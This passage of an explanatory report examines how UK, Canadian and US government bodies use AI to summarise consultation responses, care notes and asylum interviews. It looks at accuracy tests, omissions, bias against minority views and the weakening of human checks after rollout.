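Average accuracy can hide poor results for one group, such as people who write in a second language. The Department for Transport's evaluation of CAT found no evidence of systematic differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. Scores were less than three percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents, and this difference was not consistent across questions and measures. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reported that CAT was systematically less accurate for specific demographic groups, but the evaluation does not support this.

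But the test was fairly small. It used 3,612 answers to three questions from people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, who probably write more fluent English than some members of the public. Only seven had no formal qualifications and 11 were 70 or over, too few to analyse. The test also covered only theme mapping, so it could not show whether CAT overlooks some groups' concerns when it draws up the list of themes. The department accepted that it could not rule out bias.

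DWP's consultation allowed a larger check, but only for disability. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers marked about 4.4% of answers from each group as raising something outside the list. These results are reassuring about disability in general, but they can't show whether Consult did worse for people with a particular condition, because the consultation asked only a single yes-or-no question.

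### A correct ranking with many wrong labels

The Incubator argues that knowing which themes are most common matters more to policy officials than exact counts, so it compared how themes ranked before and after DWP's reviewers made their changes. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places.

That result is possible even when many responses are misfiled. The table uses the walk-in clinic example again, with 10,000 people responding and each raising one theme. All the figures are invented.

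| Theme | Responses that raise it | Responses the tool files under it | Correctly filed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Waiting times | 3,000 | 3,100 | 1,900 |
| Cost | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| Parking | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Interpreters | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 |

The tool misfiled a quarter of the responses, but the ranking is correct because most of the errors cancel out. For example, it filed 800 responses about travel under waiting times and 700 about waiting times under travel. An official can still see which concern is biggest, but if they read the responses filed under waiting times to find out what patients experienced, nearly 40% will be about something else.

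The counts omit everyone who asked for an interpreter, but this barely affects the average F1 score. The average is 0.75, close to the real tools' scores, and would rise only to 0.76 if engineers fixed the interpreter theme completely. The ranking test would not reveal the problem either, because the Incubator left out themes that fewer than 5% of responses raised. It did so because a handful of changes can move a rare theme several places, but in a question with 5,000 answers, the test would exclude a concern that 240 people shared.

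DWP's reviewers could also mark an answer "none of the above" if it made a substantive point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.5% of answers, or about 3,200 in the second phase. The Incubator took the low rate as a sign that the list of themes was complete enough. It probably was for common concerns, but the rate alone can't show whether those 3,200 answers contained scattered remarks or a few rare concerns that mattered.

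CAT deals with rare concerns more directly, by separately listing "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that could be important for policy. Officials kept most of them in the live trials. But the blind test covered only main themes, so it did not measure how many such points CAT misses.

Even common themes can change places when their counts are close. In one of CAT's blind tests, two-thirds of the themes had very similar counts, and the correlation between the tool's ranking and the human one was only 0.51, compared with 0.86 overall. The Water Commission published a ranking of the top themes among 361 people who had answered "other" to a question about their priorities. Climate resilience came third at 11%, holistic water management fourth at 10%, and regulation and accountability fifth at 9%, so only about four responses separated each theme from the next.

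In internal guidance, the Department for Transport tells officials to write "a dominant view was..." instead of giving an exact percentage. Its tool also gives a confidence interval for each theme, which shows how much the count would vary with a different set of respondents but does not account for wrong labels. The developers had hoped to use the models' probabilities to flag doubtful labels, but the models gave probabilities close to 100% for every label the team tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

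### Greater Cambridge and the measurement of time

Local councils are testing AI on planning consultations. The University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, developed PlanAI and trained it on 15 years of local consultation data. It groups comments by policy area or site and writes summaries. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry, reported that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand.

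The ministry gave a further £45,000 for a stress test with five more authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. They vary in size and use different consultation software, so this is a better test of whether the tool works outside Cambridge. The authorities supplied figures on how long earlier consultations had taken to summarise, and planning officers began checking whether PlanAI's summaries captured the responses. In the February post, the Liverpool professor in charge said the approach had worked well in all five, but the post gave no accuracy scores. To measure errors, the authorities would need to compare a sample of the tool's summaries with summaries written by people who had not seen them.

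Greater Cambridge has also tried a related tool that, unlike Consult and CAT, summarises each comment on its local plan as it is made and lets the person amend the summary before submitting it. A resident who wrote about flooding can correct a summary that mentions only traffic. But residents have no similar opportunity to correct the later report that combines thousands of comments.

### From the first trial to the waiting list

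The amount of human checking in Consult's trials has varied, and so has its independence.

| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| First test, completed November 2024 | Two advisers and a senior adviser labelled 600 answers themselves |
| Scottish consultation, 2025 | Officials read all 2,207 responses and corrected Consult's labels |
| Water Commission, 2025 | Two groups of experts reviewed a sample, and checks took 22 hours |
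| DWP consultation, 2025 | 125 people corrected labels on 87,738 answers, and reviewers checked 3,400 more after the consultation closed |
| Waiting list, 2026 | The public notices set no amount |

DWP's reviewers checked far more answers than the advisers in the first test, but they corrected Consult's coding instead of coding the answers independently. This makes their labels a weaker sample to compare Consult's against, despite the larger number.

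The government said early on that officials would do less checking. Its press release on the Scottish trial announced that Consult would "soon be used on major consultations without officials manually reviewing every response individually". Officials would still review the themes and look through the results on the dashboard. The government also promised further tests before a final decision on rollout, and it ran them on the water and benefits consultations. DWP's reviewers checked a sample so that the department could decide whether to let Consult map all the responses, and the last 3,400 answers were used to check that its performance had held up after the consultation closed.

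In July 2026, the UK government's *Consult* (2026) invited civil servants to join a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity. By early September, the Incubator for AI could not take on new consultations and was testing the tool on a few live ones. Both notices gave 2027 as the date for a wider rollout. Consult is not yet in routine use across government, because someone still has to decide to use it for each consultation and wait for access.

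Neither notice states how many responses departments will have to code by hand once the tool is generally available. For CAT, the Department for Transport has already decided that its officials must review the list of themes, but that a formal check of the labels is optional.

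## What do AI summaries leave out, and who would notice?

Unlike an official checking one of Consult's labels, an official reading a summary usually doesn't have the responses in front of her, so she has little chance of catching some errors.

### Fabrications and omissions

Suppose a council plans to end its evening bus services. A resident writes that she could accept this if the bus to the hospital kept running, because she has dialysis there three nights a week. A tool summarises her letter as "accepts the cuts and suggests a tram". This summary contains two kinds of error. The tram is a fabrication, which is something a summary states that is not in the source record. The missing hospital bus is an omission, which is something that matters in the source record but is left out of the summary.

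An official who knows that nobody in the town has ever proposed a tram may well question a summary that mentions one, and she can search the letter for the word. An invented complaint about fares is harder to spot, but it still gives her a specific claim to check. If the summary leaves out the letter's mention of dialysis, nothing in it would prompt her to look for that, and she would have to read the letter to find out.

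Omissions are harder to check for than fabrications, and the difference grows with the number of letters. If a summary of a thousand letters contains 20 statements, a checker can look for evidence for each statement and stop once she finds it. To be sure that nothing important is missing, she would have to read all thousand letters. Some tools link each statement to the letters behind it, which makes fabrications easier to find. These links help little with omissions, because none of them leads to a letter that was left out of the summary.

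### Summaries of care notes

Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, found a way to detect omissions without first deciding what a good summary should contain. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, he used a language model to change the gender in social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in one London local authority. For example, a description of Mrs Smith, who had dementia and lived alone, became the same description of Mr Smith. Rickman left out texts that would make no sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

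Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Since the two versions described the same needs, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure, while Google's Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. Gemma also used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often about their medical history. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

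Gemma could have been adding made-up illnesses to the men's summaries or omitting real ones from the women's. To find out, Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and checked whether each was in the original. He found only 18 fabricated terms across all four models, or about one in every 1,600 summaries, and concluded that the differences came mainly from omissions. The search covered only diagnoses, so it would have missed other fabrications, such as a fall or a daughter that the original didn't mention.

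Both newer models date from 2024 and were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and no text was longer than 500 words. Rickman also did not measure whether women would have received less care, and a care manager who visits Mrs Smith may correct the impression the summary gave. But the manager would have no reason to doubt the summary itself, since "health complications" is accurate. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of pairs. Llama 3's good result also means that an office has to test the particular model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

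### Opinions that few people share

A summary of a consultation has to leave out most of what people wrote, and it may leave out some people's views more often than others'. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans about tariff policy and another 1,000 how AI was changing their lives. Language models summarised all the answers to each question, and the researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

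The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they counted the opinion of anyone who said it differed from that of most people in the United States. Second, they used software that converts each answer into numbers representing its meaning, groups answers by stance or topic, and picks out those least like their neighbours. One of these came from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The two methods mostly picked out different people, because someone can feel alone in a fairly common opinion, and the kombucha brewer did not consider their own view unusual.

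People who considered themselves a minority scored lower than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Unusual answers also scored lower than the rest, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the answers at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

These gaps are modest. On the five-point scale people used to rate summaries earlier in the study, 0.08 is a little under two-thirds of a point and 0.02 is about a sixth. The scores came from a model that the researchers had trained on those ratings. They correlated only moderately with people's own scores (about 0.48), though much better than general-purpose models' scores did. If the model tends to give hesitant or eccentric answers low scores however well a summary covers them, it would exaggerate the gaps.

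A lower score doesn't always indicate an error, either. A summary of how AI is changing people's lives can reasonably leave out kombucha. The dialysis patient's letter may be just as unusual, but a council would want to know about it. An official who sees both can tell which one matters, while a summary that favours common views may leave out both.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that agencies should use AI anyway, because they struggle to learn anything from huge volumes of repetitive comments and language models can do work that would otherwise take teams of trained people. They accept that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. Neither the opinion study nor Rickman's compared the models with people who had summarised the same texts, so these experiments don't show whether officials do better.

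### First-hand experience

Models may also favour certain kinds of argument. US federal agencies generally have to invite public comments when they propose a rule. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, sent to 44 agencies over ten years. They then asked several language models for changes to the proposed rules in 558 cases, and compared the answers with what people had written. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

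| Share of claims that... | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| concern procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| appeal to values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| draw on experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |

Spangher and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the legal language of a proposed rule makes models write more like lawyers and agency staff. Telling the models to write as a particular group, such as a labour union, changed their stance more than the substance of their arguments.

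The researchers warn that a tool which summarised a hundred thousand comments in this way would tell an agency only what "the median lawyer" would have said. They infer this from an experiment in which models wrote their own comments. A model that summarises the public's comments is given the accounts of experience and may well keep them. The dataset is public, so someone could test this by having a model summarise comments from it and measuring how much of the experience the summaries include.

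The question is worth testing because an agency's lawyers can probably think of the procedural objections themselves, but are much less likely to know that a patient takes the evening bus to dialysis.

### Canada's summary of its AI consultation

Canada's report on its AI strategy consultation was drafted partly from the output of four language models. ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time" and said that human reviewers had ensured a "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

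The department took some care over rare opinions by consulting outside researchers, who suggested a way of using reports by the government's AI task force to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED did not explain how this worked. If it used the experts' reports to help decide which rare opinions were meaningful, an opinion that no expert shared would have been at a disadvantage.

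Readers can infer little about omissions from ISED's stated success rate of at least 90%. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, thought the department had explained too little of its method. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost asked how staff had checked the AI-written passages and why the department needed four models. But even a perfect, fully documented score would measure only how well the pipeline sorted responses, and the report could still have left out an entire theme.

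Readers can find some omissions just by reading the report. ISED received almost 300 policy papers and letters that did not answer its questions. The report states that it summarises only those from businesses, government organisations and non-governmental organisations, but it does not explain why it leaves out those from private individuals and academics.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa found another omission by comparing the report's main text with its conclusion. She pointed out that the main text mentions calls for "meaningful regulation" and for strict rules on generative AI, with penalties, while the conclusion mentions only "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" on measures such as certification and audits. She slightly overstated the change, because the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, as a security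 measure. But someone who read only the conclusion would not learn how strongly some people wanted new rules.

### Comparing the summary with the experts' reports

For his comparison with the 32 task force reports, Michael Geist asked ChatGPT and Perplexity for the main themes and areas of disagreement. The table shows some of his findings beside ISED's text.

| Subject | The experts' advice, according to Geist | ISED's summary |
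|---|---|---|
| Canada's main weakness | It does excellent research but fails to put it to use | Mentions the gap between research and the market, as one priority among many |
| Speed | Countries that hesitate fall behind, and slow government is partly to blame | Calls for faster procurement and funding but does not mention the cost of delay |
| Grants | Some experts think grants shield companies from the market | Recommends targeted grants and government purchasing, with no criticism of grants |
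| Regulation | Some want it quickly, while others fear it will slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies | Reports "widespread support" for safeguards and no disagreement |

Geist is right about regulation, but he went too far in writing that the summary does not engage with procurement. The summary recommends that the government act as an early customer for Canadian companies, but leaves out the argument that buying from companies works better than giving them grants.

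Geist's method may also have influenced what he found. He asked his tools about disagreement, whereas ISED said its models were to identify common themes. That alone could make two summaries of the same reports differ, even if nobody wanted to soften anything. But ChatGPT's output is not the only evidence for Geist's finding. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at the department, went through some of the reports and concluded, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, that the experts often agreed on the diagnosis but not on the "prescriptions".

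ISED did not say which passages the pipeline had written, so an outsider can't tell whether the models or the officials removed the disagreements. Scassa made the fair point that people also put their own spin on summaries, but she worried that describing a technical process can make the result look more objective than it is.

The government says the report was never meant to give details. ISED stated that its conclusions were "summarizations" and did not offer a "granular view" of the responses. When BetaKit asked how the department had weighted the responses, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the published data but did not answer. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who specialises in data governance, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to provide "a flavour" of the discussion. The summary also reported that the public was divided between optimism and scepticism. These are reasonable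 defences of a short report if the officials writing the strategy have read more than the summary.

### Does reading a summary count as considering the responses?

In England, the courts set standards for consultations long before governments used AI to read the responses. In a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent, the High Court adopted four rules of fair consultation, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. One requires the decision-maker to take the responses into account conscientiously. This duty of "conscientious consideration" does not oblige a minister to agree with anyone, or to read every response personally.

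Courts have long allowed officials to summarise material for ministers, but a serious omission can make the decision unlawful. In the best-known example, a mining company told the Australian government that an official report misjudged how granting land to Aboriginal people would affect the company's uranium prospect. The department's briefing left this out, and in 1986 the High Court of Australia held that the minister had failed to consider something he was bound to consider. The English Court of Appeal drew on that reasoning in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava. Under this approach, a summary may leave out minor points but must include anything the law requires the minister to consider.

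The duty is more specific in the United States, where, as Spangher and colleagues explain, courts require agencies to respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it would, if correct, give the agency a reason to change the rule. An engineer's comment showing that a safety valve fails in cold weather is significant even if nobody else mentions the problem, while ten thousand copies of the same postcard may not be.

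A summary that ranks themes by popularity is therefore a poor guide to what an agency has to answer. The duty to answer does make omissions easier to notice, because the engineer can look for a reply when the agency publishes the final rule. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of comments to a response, but this is weak evidence of neglect because many comments are copies from campaigns and others raise nothing that needs an answer.

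At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments. The best legal argument for this is that no decision-maker could read them all. In 2017, for example, the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules. A tool can at least process every comment, whereas officials who work from a sample leave the rest unread.

The argument against it is that the older cases concerned summaries written by people. An official who left out the hospital bus would have read the letter and thought the point unimportant, and could explain why to a court. If a model leaves it out, perhaps nobody has considered the point, and the minister can hardly have considered it conscientiously. An office is safer if staff read the responses that fit no common theme before the minister decides. If it relies on the summary alone, it won't know whether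 it has missed something it had to consider.

A resident who suspects an omission has an advantage in court because she knows exactly what she wrote. But she also needs to see the summary the minister read, which may not be the one the government published.

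## What happened when AI summaries became routine in British asylum cases?

People who apply for asylum in Britain have even less chance of spotting an omission in an AI summary than people who answer a consultation, because the Home Office, the ministry that decides their claims, does not tell them that it uses AI to summarise their interviews or show them the summary. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for the caseworker deciding the claim. A second tool searches and summarises the ministry's information about applicants' home countries.

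A detail missing from a summary can decide a case. The caseworker has to judge whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, often with little evidence beyond the applicant's own account. Suppose a man says early in his interview that police searched his home in March, and adds an hour later that they came back in May and he fled that night. If the summary mentions only the first search, a caseworker who relies on it may wonder why he waited two months to leave, and doubt his story.

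### The pilot

The Home Office tried the summary tool in two of its decision-making units in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), 60 decision-makers used the tool in May and June and 45 in September and October, while another 15 worked without it in each phase. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that the review took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

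Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish the standard the specialists applied, or how many rejected summaries contained fabrications and how many had omissions.

The pilot tested the tool together with this check, which removed the worst summaries, so the other results reflect both. The 23 minutes include only decision-makers' time, not the time specialists spent checking. The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard. That is mildly reassuring, but a specialist had approved every summary behind those decisions, and the Home Office did not give the sample size.

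Users had mixed opinions of the summaries. Of the 26 people who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Six people were not fully confident in it, which is the 23% that campaigners often quote. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, so the Home Office left their answers out. It also interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. However, the tests of consultation tools suggest that people are not very good at noticing such influence.

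The summaries did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time because the references were missing. A caseworker puzzled by the man's two-month delay would have to look through the whole transcript to find the second search.

The Home Office acknowledged that it had chosen the pilot units because they were available, that participants had reported their own times, and that there were too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. It recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring its accuracy and use continuously in the early stages, and evaluating it fully after deployment.

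Ministers presented the results less carefully. Byline Times (2025) reported that the asylum minister, Angela Eagle, promoted the time savings in a radio interview on the day the evaluation came out, and that the government's briefing to the media did not mention the evaluation's more alarming findings. The following February, her colleague Mike Tapp (2026) put the saving at "up to an hour" per case in *Immigration*, a written answer to Parliament. This figure appears to be the sum of 23 minutes from this pilot and 37 from the search tool's pilot, although the two pilots took place in different units. The Home Office had not measured how much time someone saves by using both tools.

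### The rollout

In *Asylum*, a written answer given in November, asylum minister Alex Norris (2025) said the summarisation tool would follow in the new year. On 20 April, in another answer headed *Asylum*, Norris (2026) told Parliament that the ministry had not yet rolled it out. On 28 April, he said in one answer that the tool had become operational on 27 April, and in another that it had not. The ministry had probably drafted the two answers at different times.

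The first of those answers matters more, because Norris had been asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that general quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that they could report errors in the search tool to a dedicated inbox. A similar approach for the summarisation tool was "being set out", although the tool was already in use. He did not mention any check that would stop a faulty summary.

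The table compares the pilot's safeguards with what replaced them. The details of the inbox and the later sampling come from freedom of information responses that Illingworth describes.

| During the pilot | After the rollout |
|---|---|
| Specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed 9% | Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026 |
| In each phase, 15 decision-makers worked without the tool | All caseworkers have the tool |
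| The Home Office compared the quality of decisions made with and without it | General quality checks on decisions continue, but do not cover the summaries |
| Users answered a survey, and 11 gave interviews | Caseworkers can write to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months |
| The Home Office published an evaluation | It plans further evaluations |

The first change matters most. In the pilot, a specialist who compared the man's summary with his transcript could have removed the summary. Now it will almost certainly reach the caseworker. The Home Office's evaluation did not recommend ending these checks, and it contained no evidence that caseworkers could do without them. The Home Office could fairly reply that no office can check everything forever, and that comparing every summary with a 50-page transcript would use up much of the time the tool saves.

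The inbox is a weak substitute because caseworkers can only report errors they notice, and busy staff may not write in even about those.

The general quality checks already had problems before the summarisation tool arrived. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that none of the main decision-making units met the target for 75% of decisions to receive one of the top two quality scores. His inspectors put the share at 54% for the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the figures. Senior caseworkers are also supposed to check the work of the specialists who assess decisions, but some units did not do these checks. In those that did, only 38% of the assessments were satisfactory.

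These results also partly support using the tool. Caseworkers plainly made many mistakes without AI, so a summary with occasional errors might still improve their work. The comparison group in the pilot could have helped to show this, but the pilot's specialists had already removed the bad summaries.

### The 203 summaries

Much of what is known about the tool's use since its rollout comes from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Over six months it gathered ministers' letters, freedom of information responses and answers to eleven written questions from two MPs. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of the summaries it generated between April and July.

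The 203 is an official figure, but the 0.3% is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth explains that the ministry handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months, and 203 is about 0.3% of that. But the tool only became operational at the end of April, and the ministry may not have summarised an interview for every case. If the tool produced only 20,000 summaries, the share would be about 1%. With either figure, specialists probably left the great majority of summaries unchecked.

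Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 had neither result. Specialists send a summary to a second review if it fails or if they flag it for another reason, so they had probably flagged these 19. Together with the 45 failures, that would make 64 second reviews, eight more than the 56 reported. Those eight summaries may have been waiting for their review.

At the second review, 30 of the 56 failed. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the sampled summaries were unfit for use at the first review and 15% at the second, "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. Those percentages represent 45 and 30 of 203 summaries. If the second review is final, 15% is the better estimate of confirmed failures. If specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate could be about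 five percentage points higher or lower.

The comparison with the pilot is less reliable because the Home Office used a different standard. In the pilot, specialists rejected summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if specialists found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or below for consistency (factual agreement with the interview). An accurate but rambling summary might have passed in the pilot and failed later.

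Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. Illingworth noticed that a low relevance score is not among the grounds for failure, and concludes that a summary cannot fail on relevance. The Home Office's wording of the rule supports him, except that a specialist who found that a summary had left out the main reason for a claim could still fail it as not useful for orientation.

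But the rule does not require the specialist to do so. A summary of the man's interview that accurately reported the March search, his arrest record and his route to Britain would give a caseworker a good orientation, and it could pass even if it left out the May search. The published failure rate may therefore miss some of the omissions that matter most.

### Do caseworkers still read the transcript?

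The Home Office's main defence is that a faulty summary should do little harm because the caseworker also reads the transcript. In April 2026, Norris also told Parliament that decision-makers cannot use the tool by itself to decide a claim. Both statements describe the ministry's official procedure. As with the housing department's manual, staff may do something different on a busy day.

Illingworth argues that ministers can't claim both that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read everything, because those minutes came out of the time spent reviewing the transcript. He has a point, but caseworkers could also save time without reading less. A caseworker who returns to a claim some time after the interview may need to remind herself what it was about. A summary can speed that up, and people usually read a full account faster when they already know its outline. Users in the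 pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. The evaluation recorded how long people took but not how much they read, so it can't settle the matter.

Caseworkers are under pressure to save time. Tuckett reported that the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and that 84% of the decision-makers who answered his inspectorate's survey believed senior managers put quantity before quality. Over about a year, 42% of decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. If that turnover continues, most caseworkers will soon have never prepared a decision without an AI summary.

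Reading the transcript doesn't help if the interview was poor. Most decision-makers told the inspectors that they had too little time for interviews, which were meant to last two hours. The inspectors also found cases in which interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers. If an interviewer cuts the man off before he mentions May, the second search will be missing from both the transcript and the summary, and a specialist who compares them will find nothing wrong.

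### The policy search tool

The Home Office introduced its other AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, nine months earlier, in July 2025. A caseworker types a question, such as how the authorities in a country treat members of an opposition party, and the tool finds and summarises passages from official country reports. Open Rights Group says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Home Office tested the search tool from October to December 2024 with 50 decision-makers and a comparison group of 30. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their questions. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers accurately reflected the country reports and 5% were not, but only 54% wanted to keep using it. Some saw no advantage over searching the reports directly.

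The evaluation reported how confident users were in the search tool but not its error rate, and a confident user may not have opened the full report. The search tool is easier to audit in other respects. The Home Office logs every question, and caseworkers are supposed to open the full report, so an auditor could put the same questions to the tool and compare its answers with the source.

But the ministry seems to have reduced its checks here too. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the tool with the team that writes the country reports. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Caseworkers had received training, Norris said, but there was no standard operating procedure for using the tool.

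### What applicants and the public can find out

Norris told Parliament that the Home Office does not give applicants details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI on their claims. The policy is consistent in that applicants presumably never saw a caseworker's private notes either, but the caseworker who wrote those notes had read the transcript or conducted the interview, and could explain why she left something out.

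Applicants can correct the record of their interview, so the man could add the May search if the transcript omitted it. But he cannot find out that the summary omits it until he receives the decision, and perhaps not even then, because an official can call his account implausible and refuse his claim without mentioning the summary.

The public can't find out much more about either tool. Neither appears in the government's algorithm register, a public list in which departments describe the automated systems they use. The courts, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered summarising tools there. The Home Office told campaigners that development had begun before registration became mandatory and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". It has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model.

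The Home Office has assessed the tools' effects on privacy and equality, but outsiders have seen little of the results. Open Rights Group obtained only redacted versions of the data protection assessments. Tapp said in another written answer, *Asylum* (April 2026), that the Home Office was updating the equality assessments and intended to publish them "in due course", once the summarisation tool was fully operational.

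An MP asked whether the Home Office had used the *AI Playbook*, the government's guidance on AI for its own departments. Norris answered that the ministry follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the playbook. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* overstates this reply by presenting it as confirmation that the ministry did not follow the playbook's principles. Norris's answer was still odd, because the government published the playbook in February 2025, months before it rolled out either tool.

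### The legal opinion

In March 2026, a month before the summarisation tool went live, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion it had commissioned from lawyers. It is advice to a campaigning organisation, based on public information, and no court has endorsed it. The lawyers start from the fact that both tools write new text. A search engine or an index would lead a caseworker to the evidence, whereas these tools give her a version of it that may leave out crucial facts.

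Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports the lawyers' conclusion that failing to tell applicants about the tools is "likely to be unlawful" on grounds of procedural fairness. The ministry may also be breaking data protection law if a summary contains inaccurate information that the applicant has no chance to correct. Both arguments apply even if caseworkers read the full transcript.

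Other arguments depend on how caseworkers use the summaries. A caseworker who relies on a summary, like a minister who relies on a briefing, may overlook something the law requires her to consider. She may also base her decision on "material errors of fact", as the Electronic Immigration Network explains. The man's case could involve both, since the caseworker would miss the May search and wrongly believe that he had stayed for two months without further trouble. The Home Office would answer that its rules already require caseworkers to read everything. The lawyers object that no safeguard makes caseworkers compare the summary with the transcript.

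The man would probably struggle to bring such a case. He would need to know that a summary existed, obtain it and show that the caseworker had relied on it.

### Calls to suspend the tools

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, pay for an independent evaluation of their accuracy in live use and publish the results. It also wants the chief inspector to examine the tools. Tuckett's report briefly covered AI, but his inspectors finished their work before the summarisation tool became operational.

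The campaigners also question whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. They calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures are poor evidence against the tools, because the Home Office may have had fewer claims left to decide. It had cut its backlog from almost 98,000 cases at the end of 2023 to fewer than 50,000 by November 2025. But the figures also don't show the savings that ministers promised.

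The Home Office maintains that AI does not replace human decisions. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the department told the Guardian that trained specialists decide asylum claims, that it regularly evaluates the tools' performance, and that it plans to publish updated results. It has also said the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists reviewed and agreed the methods of its pilots.

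The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because it says the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". Although that could be a reason to delay a large study, every caseworker already has the tools, and the Home Office's own evaluation had singled out the early stages of a rollout as the time for continuous monitoring.

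## How does routine use reduce the evidence an audit needs?

An auditor examining the Home Office's asylum tools today would have less evidence than one who examined them during the pilot, when some caseworkers still worked without AI and specialists reviewed every summary. Other offices lose evidence in similar ways, usually for understandable reasons such as saving time or protecting privacy.

British social work provides some of the clearest examples because councils have adopted AI note-taking quickly. A social worker records a visit on her phone, software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a case note. She checks the note and pastes it into the council's files. Parker (2026) wrote in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

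Suppose an elderly widow tells a social worker in January that her daughter helps her wash every morning but is moving away in June. The AI-written note records the daughter's help but leaves out the move. The social worker doesn't notice the omission, and the council decides the widow needs no home care.

### Parallel human work stops

During a trial, some staff usually carry on without the tool, and their work can serve as a comparison sample. Paying people to do what the tool already does reduces the saving, so this parallel work tends to end with the trial.

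Dumfries and Galloway, a council area in Scotland, prepared more carefully than many for its rollout of Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool. Before adopting the tool, the council measured how staff spent their working week, and it planned to do so again after a year. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, described this in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Comparing the two measurements should show whether staff spend less time on paperwork, but Morgan described no similar measurement of mistakes in their notes.

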